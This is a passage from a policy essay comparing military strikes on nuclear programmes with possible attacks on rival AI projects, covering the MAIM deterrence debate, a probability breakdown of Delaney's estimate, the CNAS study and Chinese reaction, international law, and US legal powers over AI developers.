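Before the strikes, Iran let inspectors into its nuclear facilities almost daily. On 2 July 2025 its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. An agreement in September restored some visits to undamaged sites, but Iran cancelled it in November, and inspectors never got into the bombed sites.

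### The 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026) argues that the first round of strikes had largely neutralised the nuclear programme, and that the second was hitting remaining infrastructure, the ability to rebuild and, increasingly, conventional forces. Satellite images from March showed damage to entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant. The heaviest fighting wound down in April without an agreement on Iran's nuclear work.

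Inspectors returned to Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr in June and September 2026, but not to the other key sites. In a report of 13 November, the IAEA still could not give the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium. In June Grossi had described a "widespread impression" that the material remained near the Isfahan plant. The agency's lack of information is not evidence that Iran has moved the uranium or begun to build a bomb. The agency has also had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it does not know how many centrifuges Iran could still install.

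The strikes have probably kept Iran's main enrichment plants out of use for well over a year. How much longer the delay will last depends on facts that nobody outside Iran knows. If the 60 per cent uranium is buried under collapsed rock, Iran may need years to replace it. If Iran can reach it and has a small hidden plant, the remaining enrichment might not take long. Inspectors used to collect information about Iran's nuclear work routinely. In November, after two bombing campaigns, the United States was offering $20 million for such information, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

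### The attacks that governments decided against

In the early 1960s President John F. Kennedy seriously considered using force against China's nuclear programme, with options that included small nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. The United States held back, partly because of the military drawbacks, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear facilities. William Perry, then defence secretary, later said that Washington had been "prepared to risk a war". An American general quoted by Reiter expected North Korea to respond to such a strike by invading the South. Diplomats settled the crisis with a deal, the Agreed Framework. It held for several years, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

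Fuhrmann describes several other plans. Several times in the 1980s, India considered working with Israel to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved an attack but called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant and got no encouragement.

China, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa were not attacked and went on to build nuclear weapons. Iraq and Syria, whose reactors Israel bombed, never did. This is weaker evidence for bombing than it looks, because the states left alone were, on the whole, the ones where an attack was least likely to work. Iraq and Syria each had one essential plant, were far from a bomb and could do little to retaliate against Israel. China was much larger, and North Korea could have started a devastating war with the South.

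Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, analysed every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that governments were more likely to attack or seriously consider it when they thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive, when the two states had a history of violent conflict, and when the target was very autocratic. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

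That last finding seems to conflict with the decisions on China and North Korea, where the expected consequences clearly mattered, and with India's fear of condemnation over Kahuta. The dataset covers serious plans as well as attacks, which may explain the difference. Fear of retaliation might not stop a government from planning an attack but could still stop it from launching one. If so, many governments might prepare attacks on a rival's AI project, but few would carry them out.

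### Bottlenecks and the time to rebuild

A state that wanted to stop a rival's AI project would find its first target more easily than Iran's enemies did, and in this respect an AI project is easier to stop. A frontier data centre is hard to hide, while a centrifuge plant can be so inconspicuous that the IAEA still cannot locate the one at Isfahan. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think AI projects are currently visible and open to sabotage because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

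Finding every target would be much harder with AI. Osirak and al-Kibar were one-off projects, whereas a leading AI power has dozens of large data centres. Years before the strikes on Iran, Fuhrmann argued that an attacker would have to hit several facilities there, which lowered the chance of success. AI's closest equivalent to the Norsk-Hydro works is the handful of factories that make the most advanced chips, but the attacker's own industry probably depends on them too.

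An outsider would also find it harder to judge how close an AI project is to becoming dangerous, because a half-trained model has no measure comparable to uranium enrichment. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has no convincing civilian purpose, and inspectors had measured nearly all of Iran's shortly before the bombing.

AI projects are also likely to recover from an attack faster than nuclear programmes. Iraq never rebuilt Osirak because France declined to supply another reactor, although Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay for one. But factories make AI chips by the million, and Yandex opened a replacement cloud zone within two weeks of losing its buildings. An AI project is therefore harder to stop, unless its suppliers refuse to replace what it has lost. An attacker that relies on such a refusal is not acting alone. Israel did not act entirely alone against Osirak either, because the lasting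 effect of its attack depended on France's decision.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack also depends on how advanced the programme is. A state just starting out may decide that rebuilding costs too much. One that has mastered the whole process can rebuild sooner, and its officials and scientists have careers and money invested in continuing. After an attack, it may even decide to build a weapon it had been undecided about. She offers this as a hypothesis, and there are too few cases to settle it. If it holds for AI, a leading developer would resemble an advanced programme, where an attack is most likely to backfire.

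### Knowledge and copies

Iraq's physicists kept their knowledge after the bombing of Osirak, and the programme that followed employed over 17 times as many scientists. Attackers have therefore targeted scientists as well as facilities. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* describes a dataset in which at least four countries targeted scientists from nine national programmes. The dataset includes captures, threats and injuries as well as killings. The article warns that such attacks may provoke a backlash.

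Knowledge of AI is even harder to destroy than nuclear knowledge. Companies and universities publish many of their methods, researchers move between competing firms, and anyone can download capable models. A nuclear programme also depends on skills that people learn by doing, such as building centrifuges that do not shake themselves apart. AI engineering does too, but far more people have the skills it needs, and much of what they learn ends up as code that others can run. An attack on hardware would still slow an AI team's learning, because the team, unlike a physicist working on paper, needs hardware to learn.

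The biggest physical difference between enriched uranium and an AI model is that the model can be copied. If the strikes on Iran had destroyed nine-tenths of its uranium enriched to 60 per cent, the remaining 44 kilograms would have been enough for about one bomb instead of ten. Destroying nine out of ten copies of a finished model would achieve nothing comparable, because the owner could copy the one that was left.

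Copying makes an AI project harder to stop, and much harder once training is over. A uranium stockpile grows a little every month, and a strike at any point removes whatever it reaches. An AI project has no finished weights until training ends, and then its owner can make as many copies as it wants. The weights are still useless without chips to run them on, so an attacker could limit how many copies of the model ran at once, but it would have to keep doing so for as long as the weights existed.

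After the first strike on Iran, international inspectors lost track of all its highly enriched uranium, although the material is heavy and toxic and they had been monitoring a stockpile of known size. An AI model's weights would probably be harder to track, because they can be copied and fit on a few drives that one person can carry.

### Civilian use and private owners

Several of the nuclear targets were officially civilian. Osirak was a research reactor under IAEA inspection, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr in the 1980s while it was under construction. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on nuclear power plants, mainly because such attacks could release radiation. No treaty protects data centres by name, though the general ban on attacking civilian objects can cover them. A burning data centre also does not spread radioactivity.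 The legal and physical obstacles to a strike may therefore be lower for AI.

An attack on a large data centre could easily do more practical harm to civilians than the attack on Osirak did, because the data centre may serve a great many customers and Osirak had none. Those customers also give the owner a better excuse for expanding. Iran had to explain why it needed uranium enriched to 60 per cent, but any company can say that it is buying more chips to meet demand. Civilian use probably makes an AI project harder to stop, because an attack would do the attacker more political damage and be harder to justify.

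An attacker may find it easier to delay or frighten off one private company than a determined dictator, but the country's AI development as a whole is harder to halt. Saddam could spend $10 billion on a secret programme during a war without asking any shareholder, whereas a company's investors may refuse to pay for rebuilding. But stopping one company leaves its competitors running, and they can hire its staff and take over its customers. If the government then steps in with its own money, the attacker faces a state programme.

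### Targets with nuclear weapons

Attackers have damaged nuclear programmes only in states that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann lists several plans to attack states that did. Some American officials called for a preventive strike on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered hitting Chinese nuclear sites during a border crisis in 1969, but neither attack happened. After Israel destroyed Osirak, Libya looked for partners to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona and found none. Iraq is the only country in his survey that fired on the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed state. It launched Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 war, but they landed far from the reactor.

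The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. This makes their AI projects much harder to stop, and it limits what the nuclear cases can teach us, because there is no successful attack on a nuclear-armed state's programme to study. Stuxnet was a covert cyberattack, and so less provocative than an air raid, but its target, Iran, had no nuclear weapons either, and the attackers could bomb the same plant later when sabotage had not been enough.

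### Which lessons apply to AI

Comparisons of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 suggest that peacetime attacks caused modest delays, while wartime attacks often missed important targets. The attacks that worked came long before a bomb was close, when the attacker had the least justification under international law. This lesson about timing is the most likely to carry over to AI, where a government worried about a rival faces the same choice between attacking early on weak evidence and attacking too late.

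Attacks also made the surviving programmes harder to monitor. Iraq hid its work after the 1981 attack, and Iran shut inspectors out of its damaged plants after the 2025 attacks. An AI developer that was attacked could likewise stop publishing and stop using foreign cloud services. The attacker would then know less about the project just when the developer had the most reason to hurry.

Air strikes alone did not end either of the two larger programmes. Iraq's secret programme ended with a lost war and years of inspections, and Iran's has outlasted two rounds of bombing without a settlement. Braut-Hegghammer argues that strikes do lasting good only if the attacker also addresses the security fears that made the other state want a bomb, which she thinks requires negotiation. The same would presumably hold for a state racing towards superintelligence because it feared its rival would get there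 first.

The nuclear attacks were possible largely because the targets were weak, which is not true of the countries with the leading AI projects. Israel could reach Osirak and al-Kibar with a few aircraft, destroy each in a single raid and expect little retaliation. The United States and Israel could bomb Iran in 2025 and again eight months later. A small country with a few imported data centres, no chip factories and no nuclear weapons might be as exposed as Syria was. The closest precedents for an attack on the leading projects in the United States or China are the plans that governments drew up against China and the Soviet Union but never carried out.

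## Would the attacker dare, and could a threat be enough?

Governments shelved their plans to attack nuclear-armed states partly because the targets could retaliate. Advocates of MAIM, the standoff in which rivals threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance, think a state facing a rival's superintelligence would be more willing to risk retaliation. They also think the rival would know this and hold back. If they are right, a state might stop a dangerous project without attacking it.

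### The case for MAIM

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base the idea on three claims. If only one state had superintelligence, it could overpower every other state, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear weapons. Its rivals could not trust it to refrain. Large AI projects are also relatively easy to sabotage. From these claims they conclude that rivals will sabotage any bid for dominance, and that a state that foresees this has reason not to make one.

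Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons why sabotage should be easy, besides the weak security at most laboratories. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Much of this is true today, but sabotage usually only delays a project, because developers can resume training from checkpoints or move it to spare clusters.

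MAIM's advocates expect sabotage to begin gently and become harsher if the rival carries on. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, sets out such an escalation ladder for a case in which China tries to stop the United States:

1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
2. sabotage that nobody can trace, such as hiring American criminals to cut cables or damage grid connections
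3. repeated assassinations of leading AI researchers
4. conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
5. tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
6. nuclear explosions at high altitude, to knock out electronics

He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

MAIM is a prediction that states will behave this way whether or not anyone advises them to. It is also a recommendation that they make the standoff more stable by talking about limits, admitting inspectors and leaving their own projects open to attack. A person can accept either without the other. For example, someone might expect China to sabotage American projects and still want the United States to resist.

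### Denial and punishment

In an early critique, the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted that even a believable threat would stop a determined rival. They argued that giving up the project would leave the rival about as badly off as having it wrecked, since it would lose the programme either way, and that it might still succeed if it carried on.

This is a weakness of deterrence by denial, which relies on the rival expecting to fail. Punishment would add a further loss, such as damage to its economy or armed forces. A rival that weighs up its options will race if

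(1 − *s*) × value of winning − cost of the project − expected punishment > value of holding back

where *s* is the chance that sabotage stops the project for good. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the rival, the project costs 5, and holding back is worth nothing. With no punishment, the rival should race even if sabotage works 90 per cent of the time, because the remaining chance is worth 10. To deter it, the attacker would have to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time, threaten a punishment worth more than 5, or make restraint worth more than 5.

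Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that will not give up. The rival would have to spend money on protection, leaving less for research. It might choose a less alarming method if other states tied their threats to the most dangerous one, an intelligence recursion in which AI systems do AI research without humans. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know that warnings would not stop it. They add that no state would in practice pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected such a strong response.

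Their first two points describe delay and a change of method, not deterrence. The last point depends on how much the rival thinks it would gain, and MAIM's premise is that the gain would be enormous. If winning is worth 1,000 in the example instead of 100, sabotage has to work more than 99.5 per cent of the time to deter the rival. The belief that would lead one state to attack would therefore also give its rival a reason to keep going.

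Making restraint more attractive looks more promising. If both states hold back, each avoids being dominated and is less likely to lose control of an AI. Root (2026) models the race as a game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. But the attacker then has to offer to hold back as well as threaten, because a state that sabotaged its rival while racing ahead would be asking the rival to accept defeat.

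Rehman and his colleagues also call MAIM "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the description better fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that threatening to sabotage that pursuit is self-defence. Their answer works if the rival really is pursuing dominance. But if the rival is building a cloud service that only looks like an attempt at dominance, the threat is coercion, whatever the attacker believes.

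### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work. It was clear what would trigger retaliation, since everyone could recognise a nuclear attack. Each side could see missiles coming and would know who had fired them. Enough of each side's weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate, and they would very probably reach their targets. The weapons stayed under control. And both sides understood all this. AI projects lack some of these features, and it is uncertain whether they have the others.

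Hendrycks and Khoja think this applies the wrong test. MAD works through retaliation, so it needs weapons that survive a first strike and certainty about who launched it. In MAIM a state disrupts a rival's project before suffering any attack, so it does not need to retaliate, and the threat can discourage the rival even if nobody can prove who caused the disruption. They also point out that MAD has lasted although its conditions were never fully met. They see the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force as a closer analogy.

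That is a fair reply to the points about retaliation and attribution. But the comparison with Iran has a problem, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. MAIM would have to work between the United States and China, which both have them.

Wildeford and Delaney therefore expect the target's own threats to deter the saboteur. The 2018 American nuclear posture review, which described when the country might use nuclear weapons, raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider that before wrecking an American training run, and even more before firing missiles. Its leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that similar warnings have protected the American power grid. If so, they may also protect data centres, which would greatly weaken China's threat to sabotage them.

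The two sides also disagree about whether governments will see AI as dangerous enough to fight over. Wildeford and Delaney say that most people regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous. They doubt that either government will be sure enough about superintelligence to reverse that judgement in time. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as the strategic facts change, and they say mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

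Wildeford and Delaney also question whether superintelligence would bring domination, because progress may be gradual, the trailing state may steal the leader's model, and nuclear forces may survive whatever the model invents. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become decisive once machines do the research. They say that leading companies are planning for that, and that no government can base its security on the hope that those companies are wrong.

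The target could resist instead of giving in. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the United States could promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its data centres and make its progress difficult to follow. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than a badly coordinated standoff. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat such hardening as evidence of hostile intent if the state also refused to negotiate. A state that fortified its laboratories for fear of sabotage could therefore give its rival a justification for attacking.

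### Delaney's 25 per cent

Delaney later put numbers on the argument. He breaks it into three premises, again with China trying to stop the United States.

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 per cent).
- If so, China acts, and its attacks delay American AI development by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If both are true, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent).

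Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 per cent. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, not measurements, but they let readers see where the disagreement matters.

On the first premise, he thinks China will watch American AI closely, but that more of its influential figures doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence. He also thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power completely, and China would still have a deterrent if dozens of warheads survived. On the second, the logic of attacking seems strong to him, but he expects leaders to find it psychologically and institutionally difficult. On the third, he assumes most Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about supremacy, though hawks might present any concession as weakness. China has also issued many "final warnings" without acting on them,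 so Washington may think China is bluffing.

The numbers divide the future into four outcomes.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 0.3 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause six months' delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

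Delaney describes his 25 per cent as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. But his second premise, as he defines it, already includes that delay. The chance of the delay is therefore 42 per cent, the sum of the last two rows, and 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also gives way. The remaining 17 per cent is the chance that China attacks and the United States does not give way, which is the most dangerous outcome.

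The estimate also leaves out the outcome MAIM's advocates most want, in which the United States expects sabotage and never starts to race. China then has no reason to attack, so the second premise is false and the case does not count towards the 25 per cent. Delaney acknowledges that the premises affect whether the United States races at all, but his multiplication does not account for this. It estimates how often attacks lead to concessions, which is of little use in judging how often a threat would be enough.

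If only one input changes, the three matter almost equally. Raising the first by ten percentage points increases the result to 28.8 per cent, and raising it to 100 per cent would increase the result to 36 per cent. For either of the other two, the same changes give 29.4 and 42 per cent.

But the inputs are linked. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. Suppose, for illustration, that China's chance of acting is 30 per cent plus half the chance that the United States yields. This matches Delaney's figure of 60 per cent for China when the chance that the United States yields is also 60 per cent. If the American figure rises to 80 per cent, the result rises to 39 per cent, compared with 34 per cent if China's behaviour stayed the same. If it falls to 30 per cent, the result drops to 9 per cent instead of 13. American willingness to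 yield is therefore the most important input, because it affects the result both directly and through China's chance of acting.

In the same example, the United States would face fewer attacks if it looked tougher, with only a 30 per cent chance of yielding. But the chance of an attack followed by no concession would rise from 17 to 22 per cent.

Delaney says he treats the premises as "largely independent", but he does not need that assumption. He defines each premise as conditional on those before it, and such probabilities can be multiplied however closely the events are linked. Independence matters if someone estimates the inputs separately and then multiplies them. Suppose China already expects to lose its power, and superintelligence is equally likely to look overwhelming or merely very useful. If it looks overwhelming, China acts 90 per cent of the time and the United States yields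 30 per cent of the time. If it looks merely useful, the figures are reversed. Each averages 60 per cent, so multiplying the averages gives 36 per cent, but both happen only 27 per cent of the time. Using 27 per cent lowers the final result from 25 per cent to 19.

To consider whether anyone should hope that MAIM works, Delaney compares a standoff that ends in nuclear war, one that ends in a negotiated slowdown, and a race that the United States wins unopposed. The answer depends on how bad the war would be, how much the extra time would help researchers make AI safe, and how much worse it would be to share the future with China. Someone who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one.

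### When states start preventive wars

A state wages preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why the two sides may fail to reach a bargain instead. The rising state could promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was strong. If a state's chance of winning a war would fall from 50 per cent now to 10 per cent in a few years, it might prefer to fight now if its losses from fighting were worth less than 40 per cent of what was at stake.

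The decision therefore depends on how large and how certain the shift in power looks, whether force can prevent it, how much harm the war would do, and whether anything short of war would work. With AI, the possible shift is huge but very uncertain, and the war could become nuclear.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) begins with reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers who have never dealt with it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Attacks might not eliminate the rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power to prevent an activity that looks harmless. For this last point, the paper cites Wildeford and Delaney, as well as a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on preventive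 attack in the AI race.

But they also point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war because it would not accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government might take that risk again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. They conclude that the effect of superintelligence on relations between states is very hard to predict.

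How much nuclear risk a government should accept depends on how it ranks the two disasters. Leaving aside all other costs, an attack makes sense only if

*p* × *s* × harm of domination > *q* × harm of nuclear war

where *q* is the chance that the attack would start a nuclear war, and *p* and *s* are the chances of danger and of preventing it, as in the earlier calculation about when to attack. Halfway through the training run in that example, both were 0.6, which gives 0.36. A government that thought nuclear war twice as bad as domination could accept a risk of up to 18 per cent. One that thought it ten times as bad could accept only 3.6 per cent.

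Leaders might disagree even on that comparison. A ruler who expects domination to end the regime may fear it as much as nuclear war, while most citizens would not. If the danger is that the rival loses control of its AI, both sides may face the same catastrophe. The attacker then has a stronger reason to act, but also a better chance of persuading the rival to stop voluntarily.

### How an attack could spread

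Hendrycks and Khoja expect early, limited sabotage to signal the attacker's growing alarm and willingness to go further if necessary. A cyberattack would come long before a missile strike, leaving time to negotiate.

Sabotage only works as a warning if the victim understands it. A cluster of 100,000 chips can fail 80 times a day without anyone attacking it, so hidden sabotage may look like one more fault. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that unexplained failures can discourage a developer, but a government can't learn from them whose red line it has crossed. To send a warning, the attacker has to identify itself and give up the deniability that made hacking attractive.

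A warning can also alarm the rival more than the attacker intended. Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power. A commander who finds intruders in a data centre that serves the armed forces may suspect preparations for a wider war. Rendall and colleagues describe a related danger. If one side has secretly broken into the other's systems, the victim may enter a crisis without knowing how weak it has become. Both sides could then expect to win, and neither would see a reason to back down.

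Fear of a disarming attack could make this worse. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence nearly perfect. Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. But Rendall and colleagues note that a state might be quicker to use its nuclear weapons in a crisis if it merely feared losing them.

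Taiwan is the most likely place for an AI conflict to merge with an existing one. It makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over the island. A government that would never start a war over AI might therefore attack data centres during a war that began for other reasons.

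### What CNAS recommended

*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might change the rivalry between the United States and China. It makes nine recommendations, none of which is to bomb data centres. One is to hold an exercise in which officials would work out when and how the United States might step in to keep China from building AGI. Others are to set up diplomatic channels with China and to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first.

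The study discusses bombing as an option. In passages quoted by TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the lead author, Jacob Stokes, thinks sabotage by infiltrators or hackers might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls missile and bomb attacks "the final option", the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate.

Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, presented the study at an online event on 3 September. He said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He was asking officials to do more than imagine a crisis, but still only to prepare for a decision.

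Some headlines were more accurate than others. Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, kept the word "consider". TechRadar said that Stokes wanted to bomb Chinese data centres. *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal"), published by the German technology site WinFuture (2026), said that the United States should bomb them.

CNAS's own analysis weakens the case for an attack. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and that might not work. It also finds that AGI is the guiding goal in Silicon Valley but not in China's AI community, though Beijing is making it a higher priority. An exercise could test both points before anyone chose a target.

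RAND has been running similar exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series in which a simulated national security adviser guides participants through an AI crisis. Such games can reveal which facts officials would ask for and which agency would have to supply them, but they cannot show how Chinese leaders would respond.

### The reaction in China

The state-run newspaper Global Times called the study "highly inflammatory" in an opinion piece. It said that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism", and noted that both countries have nuclear weapons. It warned that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be labelled a strategic threat. It saw the study as a sign that American efforts to contain Chinese technology had moved from rules to fantasies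 about using force, and suggested that CNAS's ideas might become policy because its people often enter government.

A commentary on the Chinese-language news site Huaqiao Wang acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a decision by the American government, but objected that such talk poisons the atmosphere. It quoted William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who said that attacking data centres because of how China might use them in future would be extremely reckless.

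Neither text is an official statement, and a state newspaper has its own reasons to sound outraged. But the reaction is a problem for anyone who hopes that threats will lead to talks. Global Times treated the study as one more attempt to hold China back, rather than as a warning about unsafe AI, which China could answer by explaining its precautions. A Chinese official who reads the study that way would be more likely to ask for hidden data centres than for inspectors.

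### What the law says

The United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of another state. It allows two exceptions. The first is force authorised by the Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions, so it will not authorise an attack on either. The second is self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

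Some governments and lawyers read that phrase literally. Others accept self-defence against an imminent attack. They usually cite the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote in the 1840s that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Very few accept preventive force against a danger that may arise later. When Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter.

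A training run is not an armed attack. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that international law limits a state's weapons only through rules that the state has accepted. If a state may build weapons, it may presumably train a model that could help it design them. Hendrycks and Khoja claim that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war. This is an argument for changing or reinterpreting the law, not a description of the law as most states understand it today.

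The ban on threats matters for MAIM in particular. In 1996 the court advised that threatening force is unlawful if using it in the same circumstances would be. A promise to retaliate after an attack can therefore be lawful. A public promise to bomb a data centre if training continues probably is not, even if nobody carries it out.

The law is less clear on cyber operations. No treaty deals specifically with their use between states, but governments have agreed at the United Nations that its Charter applies. The *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding guide written by an international group of experts, is the most widely cited. It counts a cyber operation as a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. A cyberattack that burned out a cooling plant and ruined thousands of chips would probably meet that test. Experts disagree about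 operations that damage only data, so a state that secretly corrupted a training run might not have used force in the legal sense.

The operation could still be unlawful. States may not coerce one another in matters each is entitled to decide for itself, and forcing a country to abandon its AI programme looks like a clear example. Many governments also regard serious interference with computers on their territory as a violation of sovereignty, although Britain denies that sovereignty creates a separate rule against it. A state can justify an otherwise unlawful act as a countermeasure only if the other state has already broken an obligation.

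A state that feared a runaway AI could also plead necessity, which lets a state break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The plea cannot excuse aggression, so it would not cover missile strikes, but the *Tallinn Manual* accepts it for some cyber operations. The attacker would have to show that the danger was close and that nothing else would work, which are the facts an outsider is least likely to be able to prove.

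Legal rules may not restrain a government that expects to lose its independence. But an unlawful attack would make it easier for other countries to condemn the attacker or impose sanctions on it, and the victim could claim self-defence if it struck back.

### Riding it out

One way to avoid a preventive war is to make coming second less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States do this by making its AI industry more resilient and developing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down. It draws on measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War, when each superpower became safer once it could survive whatever the other did first. Mueller also co-wrote RAND's critique of MAIM.

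Rideout reduces the harm of domination in the formula for a preventive attack. If the United States could withstand a Chinese lead in AI, it would have much less reason to bomb Chinese data centres on weak evidence and more time to find out what they were being used for. Unlike MAIM, which calls for states to keep their projects vulnerable, Rideout calls for the United States to protect its own. The American government could start without anyone's consent, and the protection would also help against hackers, accidents and ordinary wars.

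Rideout offers less to someone whose main fear is that a developer will lose control of its AI. A protected country might still not survive a hostile superintelligence, and it leaves the project that could produce one running. Rideout could also alarm China. American data centres that can survive an attack make a Chinese threat of sabotage less believable, and China might conclude that it should act before the work is finished.

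The United States could try to calm that fear by promising not to use a lead in AI to overthrow other governments. But a state that has become overwhelmingly strong can break its word, which is the problem Fearon described. Delaney suggests building the promise into American models, so that they would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government and would block any attempt to build a model without the same rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit, and China would need a way to verify that the models contained the rule.

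## What could a company, a smaller state or the host government do?

A government can try to stop a project on its own territory without risking a war. It can question the staff, read the company's records, send police to the data centre and order the power company to cut off the data centre's electricity. But it needs a law that allows it to act, and in late 2026 most of the relevant laws cover selling AI models, not training them.

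### What American law allows

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order included foreigners inside the United States, even Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers on a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

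The law firm Greenberg Traurig says this is the first time American export controls are known to have been used in this way. It reports that Anthropic considered the flaw narrow and had received no detailed written evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after more than two weeks of talks with the company about what the commerce secretary called "alignment" with US interests.

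The order stopped people from using the models, but Anthropic still had the weights and could go on training their successors. The order may have slowed research a little, because foreign employees lost access to tools that help them write code. Restricting sales can protect the public from customers who would misuse a model, but it does much less against a model that is dangerous inside the laboratory or against the development of its successor.

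Lawyers also disagree about whether the order was legal. Export rules restrict the release of "technology" to foreigners, but a customer who asks a model a question gets an answer, not the model's weights. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has suggested that an answer could count as technology if it contains information needed to develop a regulated item. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the order named the models, not their answers, and did not identify any regulated items. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had argued that month that the government should be able to block dangerous releases, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein doubts that Amodei meant an order like this one, which set no standard.

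The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, gives the president broad authority to direct private industry for national defence. President Biden used its information-gathering section to make AI companies report on their training. According to Lawfare, when defence secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the law against Anthropic, he probably meant a much stronger section that can compel companies to act. Presidents normally use that section to make companies produce things, so a president might have to stop a training run indirectly, for example by assigning the developer's chips to other work. The extension of the law that Lawfare describes ran only through September 2026.

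*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, describes this act and export controls as among the most promising existing powers. It concludes that a full system for licensing advanced models would almost certainly need new legislation.

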